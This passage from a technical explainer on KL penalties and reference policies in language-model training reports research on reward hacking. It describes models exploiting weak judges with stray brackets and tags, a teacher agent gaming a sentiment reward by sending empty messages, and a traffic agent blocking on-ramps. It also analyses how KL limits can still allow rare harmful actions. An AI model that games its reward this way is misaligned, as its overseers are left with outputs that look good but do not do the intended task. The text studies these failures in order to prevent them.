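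Developers often have a practical reason to choose a weaker reference, since they want a small final model. They first train a small model to imitate a large one (distillation), then align the small model, using its distilled, unaligned version as the reference. Cha and Cho argue for aligning the large model before distilling it, because distillation discards rare behaviors and the KL penalty then makes them hard to recover.

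Cha and Cho illustrate this with a mixture of bell curves, where each curve stands for a type of behavior. The true distribution has eight, a large model captures six, and the distilled model keeps three or four. The distilled model's samples look just as plausible as the large model's, but fewer of them fall near the target behavior. Cha and Cho then compared aligning before distillation with aligning after it, using PPO, GRPO and DPO over 20 random seeds, and repeated the comparison with SmolLM2, a family of small language models. Models aligned after distillation earned substantially lower rewards, and their results varied more between runs.

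These experiments support the recommended order, but they don't isolate the effect of the reference. The distilled model is both the reference and the starting point for training, so it samples the target behavior less often even before any penalty applies. Researchers could separate the two effects by training the distilled model with the large model as its reference.

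## Moving, resetting or dropping the reference policy

A developer who has chosen a reference policy must also decide how long to keep it. A model changes a great deal over a long training run, and a penalty for leaving the original model applies to useful changes as well as harmful ones. There are five main options:

- A fixed reference is the model as it stood when this stage of training began.
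- A reset replaces the reference with the current model at intervals.
- A running average mixes the current model into the reference a little at a time.
- The previous iterate is the model as it stood one update ago, so the reference resets at every update.
- With no reference, β is zero.

### What resets do to the optimum

For any reference, the best policy is the reference reweighted by exp(r/β). Let π_0 be the starting model. Suppose that training reaches the best policy in each round, and that this policy then becomes the next round's reference. After k rounds,

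π_k ∝ π_{k−1}·exp(r/β) ∝ π_0·exp(k·r/β)

where ∝ means that we rescale the right-hand side so that the probabilities add up to 1. The result is the same as a single round from π_0 at strength β/k, as Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive.

The table applies this to the earlier example, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, starting model probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and β = 1.

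| Round | Probabilities | KL from the last reference | KL from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74, 0.20, 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.43, 0.32, 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.13, 0.27, 0.60 | 0.30 | 2.49 |
| 4 | 0.03, 0.14, 0.84 | 0.15 | 3.67 |

No round moves the model by more than 0.30, and the four steps add up to 0.86. But the final model's divergence from the starting model is 3.67, because KL divergence, unlike distance, can be larger overall than the sum of the steps. Keeping each step small therefore does not limit the total drift when the reference moves. With enough rounds, the model gives the best response almost every time, as it would without a penalty.

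After a single round, equally good answers keep the proportions they had under the starting model. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) shows that this still holds after repeated rounds.

A running average moves the reference more smoothly. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, update the reference's parameters by

θ_ref ← η·θ_ref + (1 − η)·θ

where θ stands for the current model's parameters. If η is 1 the reference is fixed, and if η is 0 it is the previous iterate.

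Their equations imply that an averaged reference slows the model without stopping it. Suppose the reward pushes a parameter equally hard at every step, and the penalty closes a fraction c of the gap between the model and the reference. With a fixed reference, the gap grows until the penalty balances the reward, and the model stops. With an averaged reference, the gap also stops growing, but the model keeps moving at (1 − η)/(1 − η + c) of its unpenalized speed. If η is 0.99 and c is 0.01, it moves at half speed for as long as the reward keeps pushing.

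In Zhang and Ba's experiments, replacing a fixed reference with an average raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on questions that required a search engine from 31.2% to 34.8%. On six sets of mathematics problems, it raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average from 50.3% to 52.8%. Changing how the penalty was calculated had a larger effect on the search questions. Comparing the trained model's probabilities with the reference's for many possible next tokens, instead of only the sampled token, raised accuracy from 34.8% to 42.3%. An older method that also averages the reference but penalizes whole responses scored 10.6%.

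### Resets against a weaker penalty

If k rounds at β lead to the same policy as one round at β/k, a developer could skip the resets and use a weaker penalty. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on a task where models summarize Reddit posts. They used a large reward model in place of human judgment, so that they could measure the "true" reward of any summary. They trained a second reward model on 278,496 comparisons labeled by the large one, then trained the language models on the second model's scores, resetting the reference every 200 steps.

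The table shows how often the large reward model preferred a trained model's summary to the reference summary in the dataset.

| Training | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| GRPO, with resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

Resets helped three of the four models by 8 to 16 points and made almost no difference to the fourth. The researchers had already tuned β for the fixed reference, and no value they tried for Pythia 1B did as well as resetting.

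They also compared a run with resets at β = 0.3 with a fixed-reference run at β = 0.06. By the formula, five rounds with resets should match the fixed-reference run. The learned rewards, which the models were trained on, were similar at the point where the researchers expected them to match, but the true reward was much higher with resets.

Another test kept the original reference and weakened the penalty to β/i in round i, which gives each round the same ideal policy as resetting would. This worked better than a constant β but not as well as resetting.

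Since the ideal policies are the same, Ackermann and colleagues look for the explanation in the training process. A reward model sometimes gives very different scores to two answers of nearly equal quality. A policy that exploits such an error sits on a sharp peak, where a small change in its parameters would greatly reduce its reward. The reward model is more likely to be right on a flat peak, where small changes make little difference.

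In their runs, the reward rose quickly after each reset and then leveled off. If training continued past that point, the gradient shrank, the peak became flatter, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own answers. The next reset made this policy the reference, so the penalty kept the model near a region where the reward model's scores were reliable. A weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't do this. The explanation fits the finding that longer rounds worked better, although they took more computing time.

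The mathematical argument for this assumes that actions are continuous and that the true reward changes gradually between similar answers, and neither assumption fits text exactly. Resets also did less well on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, where GPT-4.1 Nano judged the answers. The last row of the table below shows a method that drops the reference policy and directly penalizes the size of the gradient.

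| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| Fixed reference | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Here, resets performed about as well as a fixed reference for the two smaller models and worse for the largest. The gradient penalty performed best at every size, which supports the idea that flatness matters but suggests that resets are an indirect way to achieve it.

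### Combining the old reference with the new

A developer can also penalize departures from both the starting model and the previous iterate. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, use the penalty

β·[α·KL(π‖π_0) + (1 − α)·KL(π‖π_t)]

where π_t is the current model before the update and α is between 0 and 1. They prove that this is equivalent to a single penalty with a blended reference, proportional to π_0^α · π_t^(1−α). The best next policy is that blend reweighted by exp(r/β).

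Even a small α limits the total drift. If the reward stays the same and we apply the rule repeatedly, each round multiplies the accumulated change by 1 − α and adds r/β. The sum r/β·[1 + (1 − α) + (1 − α)² + ...] approaches r/(αβ), so the policy approaches

π_0·exp(r/(αβ)) / Z

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the best policy for a fixed reference at strength αβ. With α = 0.5 and β = 1, our example would settle at 0.43, 0.32 and 0.26, however long training lasted. With α = 0, the sum grows forever.

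He and colleagues saw signs of this. Their method did better as they lowered α, but at α = 0 the model began exploiting the reward with needlessly long answers, and 8% of its responses never ended properly.

With α above zero, their full method beat the starting model in 92.42% of comparisons, averaged over three tasks, compared with 85.15% for GRPO. It also replaces the usual policy-gradient update with a form of weighted imitation, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the second penalty. In a cleaner comparison, they added the second penalty to PPO, an older training algorithm, and the win rate on a helpfulness task rose from 80.87% to 90.37%.

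Some of this gain may come from a weaker pull towards the starting model, since the limit depends on αβ instead of β. He and colleagues plot reward against KL divergence, and their method gets higher reward at the same divergence. But they measure its divergence as the weighted mix of the two terms, which counts only part of the distance from the starting model.

### Training for reasoning

*DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops the KL term. It argues that the restriction is unnecessary because RLHF is meant to adjust a model's behavior without moving it far from the initial model, while a model learning to solve problems through long chains of reasoning has to move far.

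"DAPO: An Open-Source LLM Reinforcement Learning System at Scale" removes the KL term and reports that a 32-billion-parameter model scored 50 points on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. An earlier DeepSeek model trained from the same base scored 47 after twice as many steps, and standard GRPO reached only 30. The paper lists how much each of its other changes added, but it does not test the removal of the KL term separately, so the result shows only that a model can reason well without it.

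DAPO still limits how far the model moves in each update. Like PPO, it caps the benefit from changing a token's probability relative to the policy that generated the response. He and colleagues treat such caps as a counterpart to a KL penalty towards the current policy. Dropping the reference in this way is therefore close to the previous-iterate option.

The type of reward probably matters more than the length of the reasoning. DAPO checks each final answer against the correct one, which gives the model fewer errors to exploit than a learned reward would. Ackermann and colleagues trained two models on grade-school mathematics problems, scoring answers either with a fixed rule or with a small language model as judge. The models' real accuracy was 3.0% and 37.5% before training, and the table shows it afterwards.

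| Reward and model size | No penalty | Fixed reference | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Fixed rule, 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Model as judge, 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Model as judge, 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the fixed rule, a reference either made no difference or hurt the model's performance. With the judge, the larger model lost nearly all its ability without a penalty, because it learned to produce stray brackets and tags that the judge scored highly. The researchers did not tune β for these runs, so a fixed reference might do somewhat better than the table shows.

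Other developers keep a very weak penalty even when they can check the answers. For *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model at NVIDIA for about 16,000 GPU hours, with β = 0.0001. They reset the reference and the optimizer's internal state whenever validation scores fell or stopped improving. They note that arguments for removing the penalty often concern base models, while their model could already reason when training began.

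Accuracy rose by 14.7 points on mathematics and 13.9 on coding. Scores on logic puzzles rose by 54.8, partly because the model learned the required answer format. When the team extended the first run without a reset, its score on a coding benchmark dropped sharply. After a reset with the same settings, scores kept improving. Because each reset also cleared the optimizer, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the new reference.

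*Scaling Up RL* suggests that resets work because the KL term otherwise grows until it dominates the objective. If so, a weaker or declining penalty should be a good substitute for resets, but Ackermann and colleagues tested this and did not find that it was.

With β this small, the reference hardly affects the optimal policy. If a correct answer earns one point more than a wrong one, the optimal policy multiplies the reference's odds of choosing it over the wrong one by exp(10,000). If the penalty helps, it must be by stabilizing training. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports the same pattern, with runs that easily collapsed at β = 0 and recovered at β = 0.0001. Zhang and Ba also needed a small positive β to prevent collapse when they trained all of a model's parameters.

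The previous iterate can also provide this steadiness. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained small models from scratch, with no earlier model to use as a reference, and penalized departures from the policy that had generated the latest responses. Without that penalty, GRPO's errors increased during training on tasks with rare rewards. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) resets the reference periodically for a similar reason. It rewards shorter reasoning, and a model that changes too quickly can learn to stop early and forget how to reason.

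Developers have not settled on whether to keep the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues list the 2025 reports on GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 as dropping it and the 2025 report on Kimi K2 as keeping it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) includes the penalty but notes that weakening or omitting it can work better in domains such as mathematics. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) sets the penalty's coefficient, β, to zero for agents that use tools over many steps.

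That same month, *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) kept the original model as the reference through several rounds of training. It applied the penalty only to tokens that the reward provided no reason to change, and it trained the model to imitate the original's answers to about 2,500 general prompts per round. These measures address the risk that the model forgets what it knew, which, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* points out, nothing in an objective with β = 0 prevents.

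### The likeness to impact penalties

A fixed reference policy resembles the initial inaction baseline, because both penalize a change for as long as it lasts. Moving the reference makes it more like the stepwise baseline, which penalizes a change only once.

After two rounds in our example, the model is at 0.43, 0.32 and 0.26. With the starting model as the reference, the penalty for staying there is 0.92β for the rest of training, and there is no penalty for going back. Resetting the reference removes the penalty for staying and introduces one of 0.53β for going back. The stepwise baseline kept the rescued vase off the belt in the same way.

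A moving reference also has the weakness shown in the red-light example, where hitting the pedestrian became the default. During the third run in *Scaling Up RL*, the model started repeating its answers and failing to stop. If developers reset the reference to a model with such a habit, the penalty will discourage the new model from dropping it. The NVIDIA team corrected the problem by changing the reward to penalize responses that did not end properly.

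The analogy fails because a KL penalty compares probabilities of outputs, not states of the world. If the starting model deletes a user's files in 1% of sessions and the trained model does the same, the KL penalty for that behavior is zero under any of these references, however much damage the deletions do. But the penalty can be large if the trained model merely rewords its harmless answers.

An agent with a stepwise baseline can plan around it, for example by building a subagent. By contrast, training with resets optimizes each round separately, so the objective doesn't reward a model for preparing for the next reset.

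Drift in a policy is also easier to reverse than damage to the world. A developer who has saved the starting model can return to it exactly, however many resets have happened since. That restores the model's behavior, but not any files the model has deleted.

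## What closeness to a reference policy guarantees

Developers keep a model near a reference policy partly for safety. If the reference rarely does harm, a model close to it should rarely do harm either. How much protection this gives depends on how the objective measures closeness and whether the reference is the policy people trust.

### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

The quantilizer, designed by Jessica Taylor of MIRI, an AI safety research institute, offers the simplest guarantee. A maximizer takes the action with the highest expected utility, however strange that action is. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as those a human operator might take, and picks at random from the top fraction q, ranked by expected utility (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015).

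Let p(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution. Keeping only the top fraction q and rescaling multiplies each remaining probability by 1/q, so the quantilizer takes action a with probability Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q. If c(a) is the harm that action a does, and is never negative, then

Σ_a Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q)·Σ_a p(a)·c(a)

The expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. This holds for every possible c, so the designer doesn't need to know which harms the utility function leaves out.

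Suppose human operators cause a $1 million accident once in a million actions, for an average cost of $1 per action. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's average cost is at most $100 per action, and it causes the accident at most once in 10,000 actions. If the accident maximized the utility function, a maximizer would cause it every time.

No strategy that respects this bound achieves a higher expected utility than a quantilizer. A strategy that gave some action a probability above p(a)/q would break the bound for a cost function that is nonzero only for that action. The best strategy within the bound therefore gives the highest-ranked actions probability p(a)/q and the rest zero, as a quantilizer does.

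The bound is useful only if accidents are rare enough under the trusted distribution. If 2% of the operators' actions cause an accident, the limit for a 0.01-quantilizer is 100 times that, or 200%, which rules out nothing.

An average over the operators' actions can also hide unstated harms if unstated benefits offset them. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) considers cases where the utility function omits good effects as well as bad ones. Suppose 99% of the operators' actions have an unstated benefit of 10 and the other 1% have an unstated harm of 1,090. The average is −1, so the operators look almost harmless. But if the harmful 1% are also the actions with the highest stated utility, a 0.01-quantilizer always picks one of them.

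Many copies acting together can weaken the bound too. Suppose a disaster happens only if three copies each take an action that the trusted distribution takes one time in 1,000. If the copies act independently, the trusted distribution causes the disaster one time in a billion. Three 0.01-quantilizers can each take the action one time in ten, which makes the disaster a million times as likely. If the harms added up across the copies instead, the factor would still be 100. A designer can restore the factor of 100 by quantilizing the copies' joint plan, but each copy then has less room to improve on the trusted distribution.

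Carey tested quantilizers with flawed rewards in three simulated tasks: driving a car out of a valley, making a robot hop, and playing pinball. In all three, agents that maximized the flawed reward did badly on the true one, and the quantilizers did better. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of the human demonstrations only in the hopping task. In the other two, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

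### What a KL limit allows

A 0.01-quantilizer makes every action it keeps 100 times as likely as under the trusted distribution, so its KL divergence from that distribution is log 100, or about 4.6. Other policies with the same divergence can be much more dangerous, because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio without capping the ratio itself.

Suppose a policy raises the probability of one harmful action from p to α and leaves the proportions among the other actions unchanged. Its divergence is

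KL = α·log(α/p) + (1 − α)·log[(1 − α)/(1 − p)]

The table shows how often a policy could take the harmful action under each limit.

| Probability under the reference | 0.01-quantilizer | KL divergence of 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10^6 | 1 in 10^4 | 38% |
| 1 in 10^12 | 1 in 10^10 | 18% |
| 1 in 10^24 | 1 in 10^22 | 9% |

The quantilizer's limit on the probability of the harmful action falls in proportion to p, the reference's probability of taking that action. The KL limit falls much more slowly, halving only when the number of zeros in p doubles. For this KL budget to keep the probability of the harmful action below 1%, the reference would have to take it less than about once in 10^202 times.

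Small budgets can also allow harm. Raising the probability of the one-in-a-million action to 1% makes it 10,000 times as likely, but the divergence is only 0.08. If an error in the reward gives the action 100 points more than the alternatives, the average reward rises by 1 point. With β = 1, the penalty subtracts only 0.08 points.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) examines this problem for models trained with automatic answer checkers. A KL penalty limits how much the policy changes but not in which direction. It keeps reward hacking (earning a high reward by exploiting errors in the reward) rare only if hacking is already rare under the reference policy and the KL bound is small. The penalty doesn't depend on which accepted answers are correct, so it cannot favor the correct ones.

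In practice, a KL penalty may not reduce reward hacking. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to score well with a judge based on Qwen3-14B, then scored the results with a stronger judge. The model exploited the weaker judge to a similar degree at all the penalty weights they tried (β = 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1). They note that in 2023 Gao and colleagues also found no measurable benefit from the penalty when a more reliable judge scored the results.

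### Rewards with extreme errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely when the reward has extreme errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The reward is U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the error.

The result depends on how quickly large rewards become rare under the reference policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every positive a, the probability of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than e^(−at). If the reward is heavy-tailed with a finite average, then for any target average reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

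To build such a policy, we raise the probability of rewards above t to c/t, where c is the gain we want, and rescale the rest. The policy earns more than t on a fraction c/t of its responses, which adds about c or more to the average. If T(t) is the reference's probability of exceeding t, the divergence is roughly (c/t)·log[(c/t)/T(t)]. With a heavy tail, log[1/T(t)] grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases.

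The table gives the divergence for c = 10. The heavy tail is 1/t³ and the light tail is e^(−t). The average reward rises by about 15 with the heavy tail and 10 with the light one.

| t | Share of responses above t | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

If the true value V is light-tailed, a policy whose divergence from the reference approaches zero can't have a higher average V than the reference. The heavy tail of the reward U must then come from the error, and the policy can get unlimited reward without producing any more true value. The usual KL objective also has no maximum in this case, because the average of exp(U/β) under the reference is infinite.

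But if V and X are independent and both light-tailed, V has no upper limit, and the distribution of U is continuous, weakening the KL penalty raises the average true value without limit. Kwa and colleagues admit that independence probably fails in practice. In one of their examples, a reward model scores very good and very bad responses exactly but makes random errors on middling ones. If those errors vary more widely than true quality does, the highest scores go to middling responses with large positive errors, even though all the tails are light.

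Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models of the time, using up to 30,000 sampled texts and a search for unusually high-scoring strings. The rewards appeared to be light-tailed. If a policy gave the best string from the search as 1% of its responses, this would add about 13 nats of KL divergence (measured with natural logarithms) and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, so it could have missed extreme errors.

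The theorem shows that bad policies exist within the KL limit, not that training will find them. A developer can rule out this failure by capping the reward, but a cap creates other errors when the true value is heavy-tailed. The profits of a trading system are an example, because with a cap the system would ignore the largest gains and losses.

### Penalizing large ratios more heavily

The χ² (chi-squared) divergence penalizes large probability ratios much more than KL divergence does:

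χ²(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y)·[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − 1

Raising the probability of the one-in-a-million action to 1% gives a χ² divergence of 100, but a KL divergence of only 0.08. A 0.01-quantilizer has a χ² divergence of 99. If χ² divergence is capped at that value, a policy can take the harmful action 1% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the quantilizer and 38% under the KL limit.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) place these measures on one scale, the Rényi divergences. Order 1 is the KL divergence, order 2 is log(1 + χ²), and infinite order is the logarithm of the largest ratio, which for a quantilizer is log(1/q). They prove that above order 1, a fixed limit on the divergence also limits how much reward a policy can gain from heavy-tailed errors. In their experiments, higher orders reduced extreme rewards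 and kept the training reward closer to a more reliable reward than the KL penalty did. The experiments used artificial heavy tails and attacks that search for high-scoring strings.

The proof covers tails that fall at least as fast as exp(−t^θ) for some positive θ, which excludes power laws such as 1/t³. A χ² limit still works for 1/t³, because raising the probability of exceeding t to 10/t gives a divergence of about 100t. But for a tail of 1/t^1.5, the divergence is about 100/√t, which shrinks to zero as t grows. The policy can then gain unlimited reward with little divergence, as it could with a KL penalty.

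### Penalizing the states a policy visits

An agent that acts over many steps can stay close to the reference in each action and still produce a very different outcome. If it departs by 0.01 nats in each of 1,000 decisions, it has departed by 10 nats in total. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a program that controls a diabetic patient's insulin. Its reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, so the program gives slightly less each time. Each dose looks ordinary, but the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

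Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalize differences in occupancy, meaning how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. This makes the penalty more like an impact penalty, which also compares states of the world. For a chatbot that gives a single response, penalizing differences in occupancy is the same as penalizing differences in actions.

Their guarantee requires the training reward to have a correlation of r > 0 with the true reward on the states and actions that the reference visits. Let G be the rise in the training reward over the reference, in standard deviations. The rise in the true reward, also in standard deviations, is at least

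(1/r)·[G − √((1 − r²)·χ²)]

where χ² compares the two policies' occupancies. Suppose r = 0.8 and G = 1. If χ² is 2, the true reward rises by at least 0.19. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can give a bound of this kind.

They tested the penalties in five environments. In the traffic simulation, for example, the training reward was average speed, and an agent without a penalty blocked highway on-ramps to keep the main road moving. The table shows the true reward, where higher is better.

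| Penalty | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Insulin (thousands) | Chatbot | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599.0 | 9.2 | 2.4 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.2 | −73.4 | 16.8 | 6.3 |
| χ², actions | −1.29 | −12.3 | −74.8 | 16.9 | 6.2 |
| KL, occupancy | −1.25 | −11.7 | −48.9 | same as actions | 6.9 |
| χ², occupancy | −1.15 | −11.2 | −47.6 | same as actions | 9.2 |
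| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.3 | −72.6 | 16.4 | 5.9 |

Every penalty prevented the worst outcomes. Penalizing occupancy instead of actions helped most with insulin, where the action penalties did no better than the reference policy. Switching from KL to χ² usually made a smaller difference. The researchers used the true reward to choose the best penalty strength for each method, which a real developer couldn't do. However, χ² and occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of strengths. Occupancy is harder to penalize because a second network has to estimate it during training.

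In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train the agent against the worst true reward that fits the assumed correlation. The resulting objective is similar, but it subtracts the square of the agent's standardized training reward from χ² and sets a different penalty strength. In the example above, when χ² is 2, this increases the guaranteed rise from 0.19 to 0.20. In all five test environments, their agents had better worst-case rewards than agents trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method. Neither guarantee covers states that the reference never visits, because a correlation measured on the reference's behavior gives no information about the true reward there.

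All these penalties also depend on having a good reference. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that staying close to a poor reference limits how well the agent can do, while weakening the penalty lets it exploit the reward again. The researchers' method corrects the reward instead, and is designed for cases where no good reference is available.

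### When the reference is only a prediction

The reference may also be an imperfect copy of the policy that people trust. A pretrained language model predicts what people would write, but it gives some probability to things they would never write. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can be close to such a model and still far from how the people the model imitates would act.

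Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator and an infinite KL divergence from people. Training doesn't prevent this, because it minimizes the forward KL from people to the imitator, which barely penalizes giving a small probability to actions people never take.

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that predicts human behavior using every computable explanation, with more weight on shorter ones. Once something happens that has never happened before, some policy can earn almost the highest possible reward from then on while staying close to the imitator. The policy's total divergence from the imitator is limited by the length of a short program that describes the event, the reward and a few other details. This limit doesn't depend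 on how long the agent acts afterwards or how safely the people being imitated behaved.

The proof pairs each explanation of human behavior with a variant in which people behave the same way until the new event, then do whatever maximizes the reward. The event has never occurred, so both versions fit all the data so far, and the imitator can't rule out the variant. If the variant's program is 20 bits longer, it has about a millionth of the original explanation's weight. The agent can then follow the variant with a total divergence from the imitator of about 20 bits, or 14 nats, no matter how long it acts.

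More data helps very little. As data accumulates, the simplest event that hasn't happened yet becomes more complex, which increases the penalty on the dangerous policy. But this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

No real model reasons like this imitator, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model from 2023. The agent played a teacher and earned a reward when its student replied with positive sentiment. Mixtral played the student and was also the reference policy. The researchers strictly limited the agent's total divergence from the reference to 10 or 20 nats over each 256-token conversation.

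The agent learned to send empty messages. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, so a long run of empty messages earned a high total reward. Most of the agent's divergence from Mixtral came when it first switched to silence. After that, Mixtral also predicted more silence, so continuing added almost no divergence. GPT-3.5 preferred the unmodified model's transcripts to those of the 10-nat agents 85% of the time.

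An agent that always does something the reference does once in 22,000 conversations has a divergence of 10 nats from the reference. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from real teachers than from Mixtral. When conversations were longer but the limit on total divergence was the same, silence was at least as common, although the average divergence per token was lower. A low average per token therefore doesn't rule out a complete change in behavior.

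The experiment shows that an agent can use a small KL budget to switch to a simple behavior and stay there. It doesn't test the claim about unprecedented events or the claim that near-optimal behavior is usually simple.

### A reference that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible explanations of human behavior and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. The leftover probability goes to asking a person for help. Suppose there are two equally plausible explanations:

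| | Action A | Action B | Action C | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | |
| Explanation 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | |
| Ordinary imitator | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.2 | |
| Cautious imitator | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

If the true explanation is in the set, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than people do. A policy's KL divergence from people is therefore no greater than its KL divergence from the imitator, so limiting the second also limits the first. The agent can't take an action that people never take, because its divergence from the imitator would then be infinite. With suitable settings, the true explanation stays in the set with high probability if it was among the original candidates.

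The imitator should ask for help less often over time, since the sum of the cubes of its probabilities of asking is finite. But nobody can compute the imitator exactly, and Cohen and colleagues had no practical approximation to test. They suggest comparing the predictions of several models, but are reluctant to rely on this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because all the models might miss the same possibility.

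Even a perfect version would keep the weakness of KL limits. A KL limit rules out actions that people never take, but if people take a harmful action one time in a million, a budget of 4.6 nats could still let the agent take it 38% of the time.

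## Is the status quo a fair baseline?

The present is the most common baseline, partly because it is the easiest to describe. Negotiators count gains from the current contract, a starting-state penalty compares everything with the world the agent found, and developers usually keep a model close to what it already was. A serious argument for starting from the present is that people have spent a long time making it suit them. But people also favor things just because they are the status quo, and some of what exists now came about through force.

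### A world that people have arranged

If a fragile vase stands intact in the middle of a busy room, somebody has probably been walking around it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this observation into a way to learn preferences. Their robot knows how its surroundings work and sees their present state, s_0. It doesn't see what Alice, who lives there, did before it arrived. For each set of preferences θ that she might have, it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that would have led to the present:

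P(s_0 | θ) = Σ P(history ending in s_0 | θ)

It then looks for the θ that makes the present most likely.

Suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times, and half of the convenient routes go through the vase. If she didn't care about the vase, it would have had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving. If she did care, it would almost certainly have survived. The intact vase therefore favors the explanation that she cares by about 1,000 to 1. The carpet provides much less evidence about her preferences, because it would look the same whether or not she liked walking on it.

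Shah and colleagues tested the method in gridworlds where the stated task left something out. A robot told only to reach a door avoided both a vase and a moving toy train. An agent penalized for any change from the starting state broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. In another test, the robot had no stated task, but it saw apples in a basket near some trees and started picking more.

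In one test, a toy train would stop unless somebody replaced its battery. Only one of two spare batteries was left, from which the robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, so it used the last one. Agents with a starting-state penalty or a relative reachability penalty let the train stop when the stated task didn't mention it, because they treated using up a battery as a side effect. Inferring what people want from the present state can therefore justify a change that using that state as a baseline would discourage.

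But the evidence can be misleading. The robot also concluded that Alice disliked batteries, since that would explain the missing one almost as well. In another room, the vase was far from any route Alice would have taken, so the robot could infer nothing about her preferences from its survival, and broke it. The robot avoided the vase when it was unsure where she had started. The method also can't learn that people want oxygen in the air, because nobody put it there. And since the inferred preferences usually rate the present state very highly, they make the robot favour doing nothing, so the researchers had to tune the weight given to the stated task.

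These worlds contain only one person. When many people share a world, its present state is mainly evidence about the preferences of those who had the power to arrange it.

### How much there is to lose

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* uses the value of the present arrangement to grade failures. The baseline value, V_∅, is what the designer of an agent can expect if nobody deploys it. The orthogonal value, V_⊥, is what the designer can expect from a course of events unrelated to human preferences, such as one that puts the world into a random arrangement at every step. (Formally, it is the simplest random course of events that is independent of the designer's reward function.) For any η between 0 and 1, performance V is η-catastrophic if

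V ≤ V_∅ − η·(V_∅ − V_⊥)

At η = 1, the agent has destroyed everything that made the baseline better than an arbitrary world. In the video game Minecraft, for example, this would be like replacing a city that players built over many years with random blocks. That is terrible for the players, but still better than what a malicious agent could do if it knew what they hated most.

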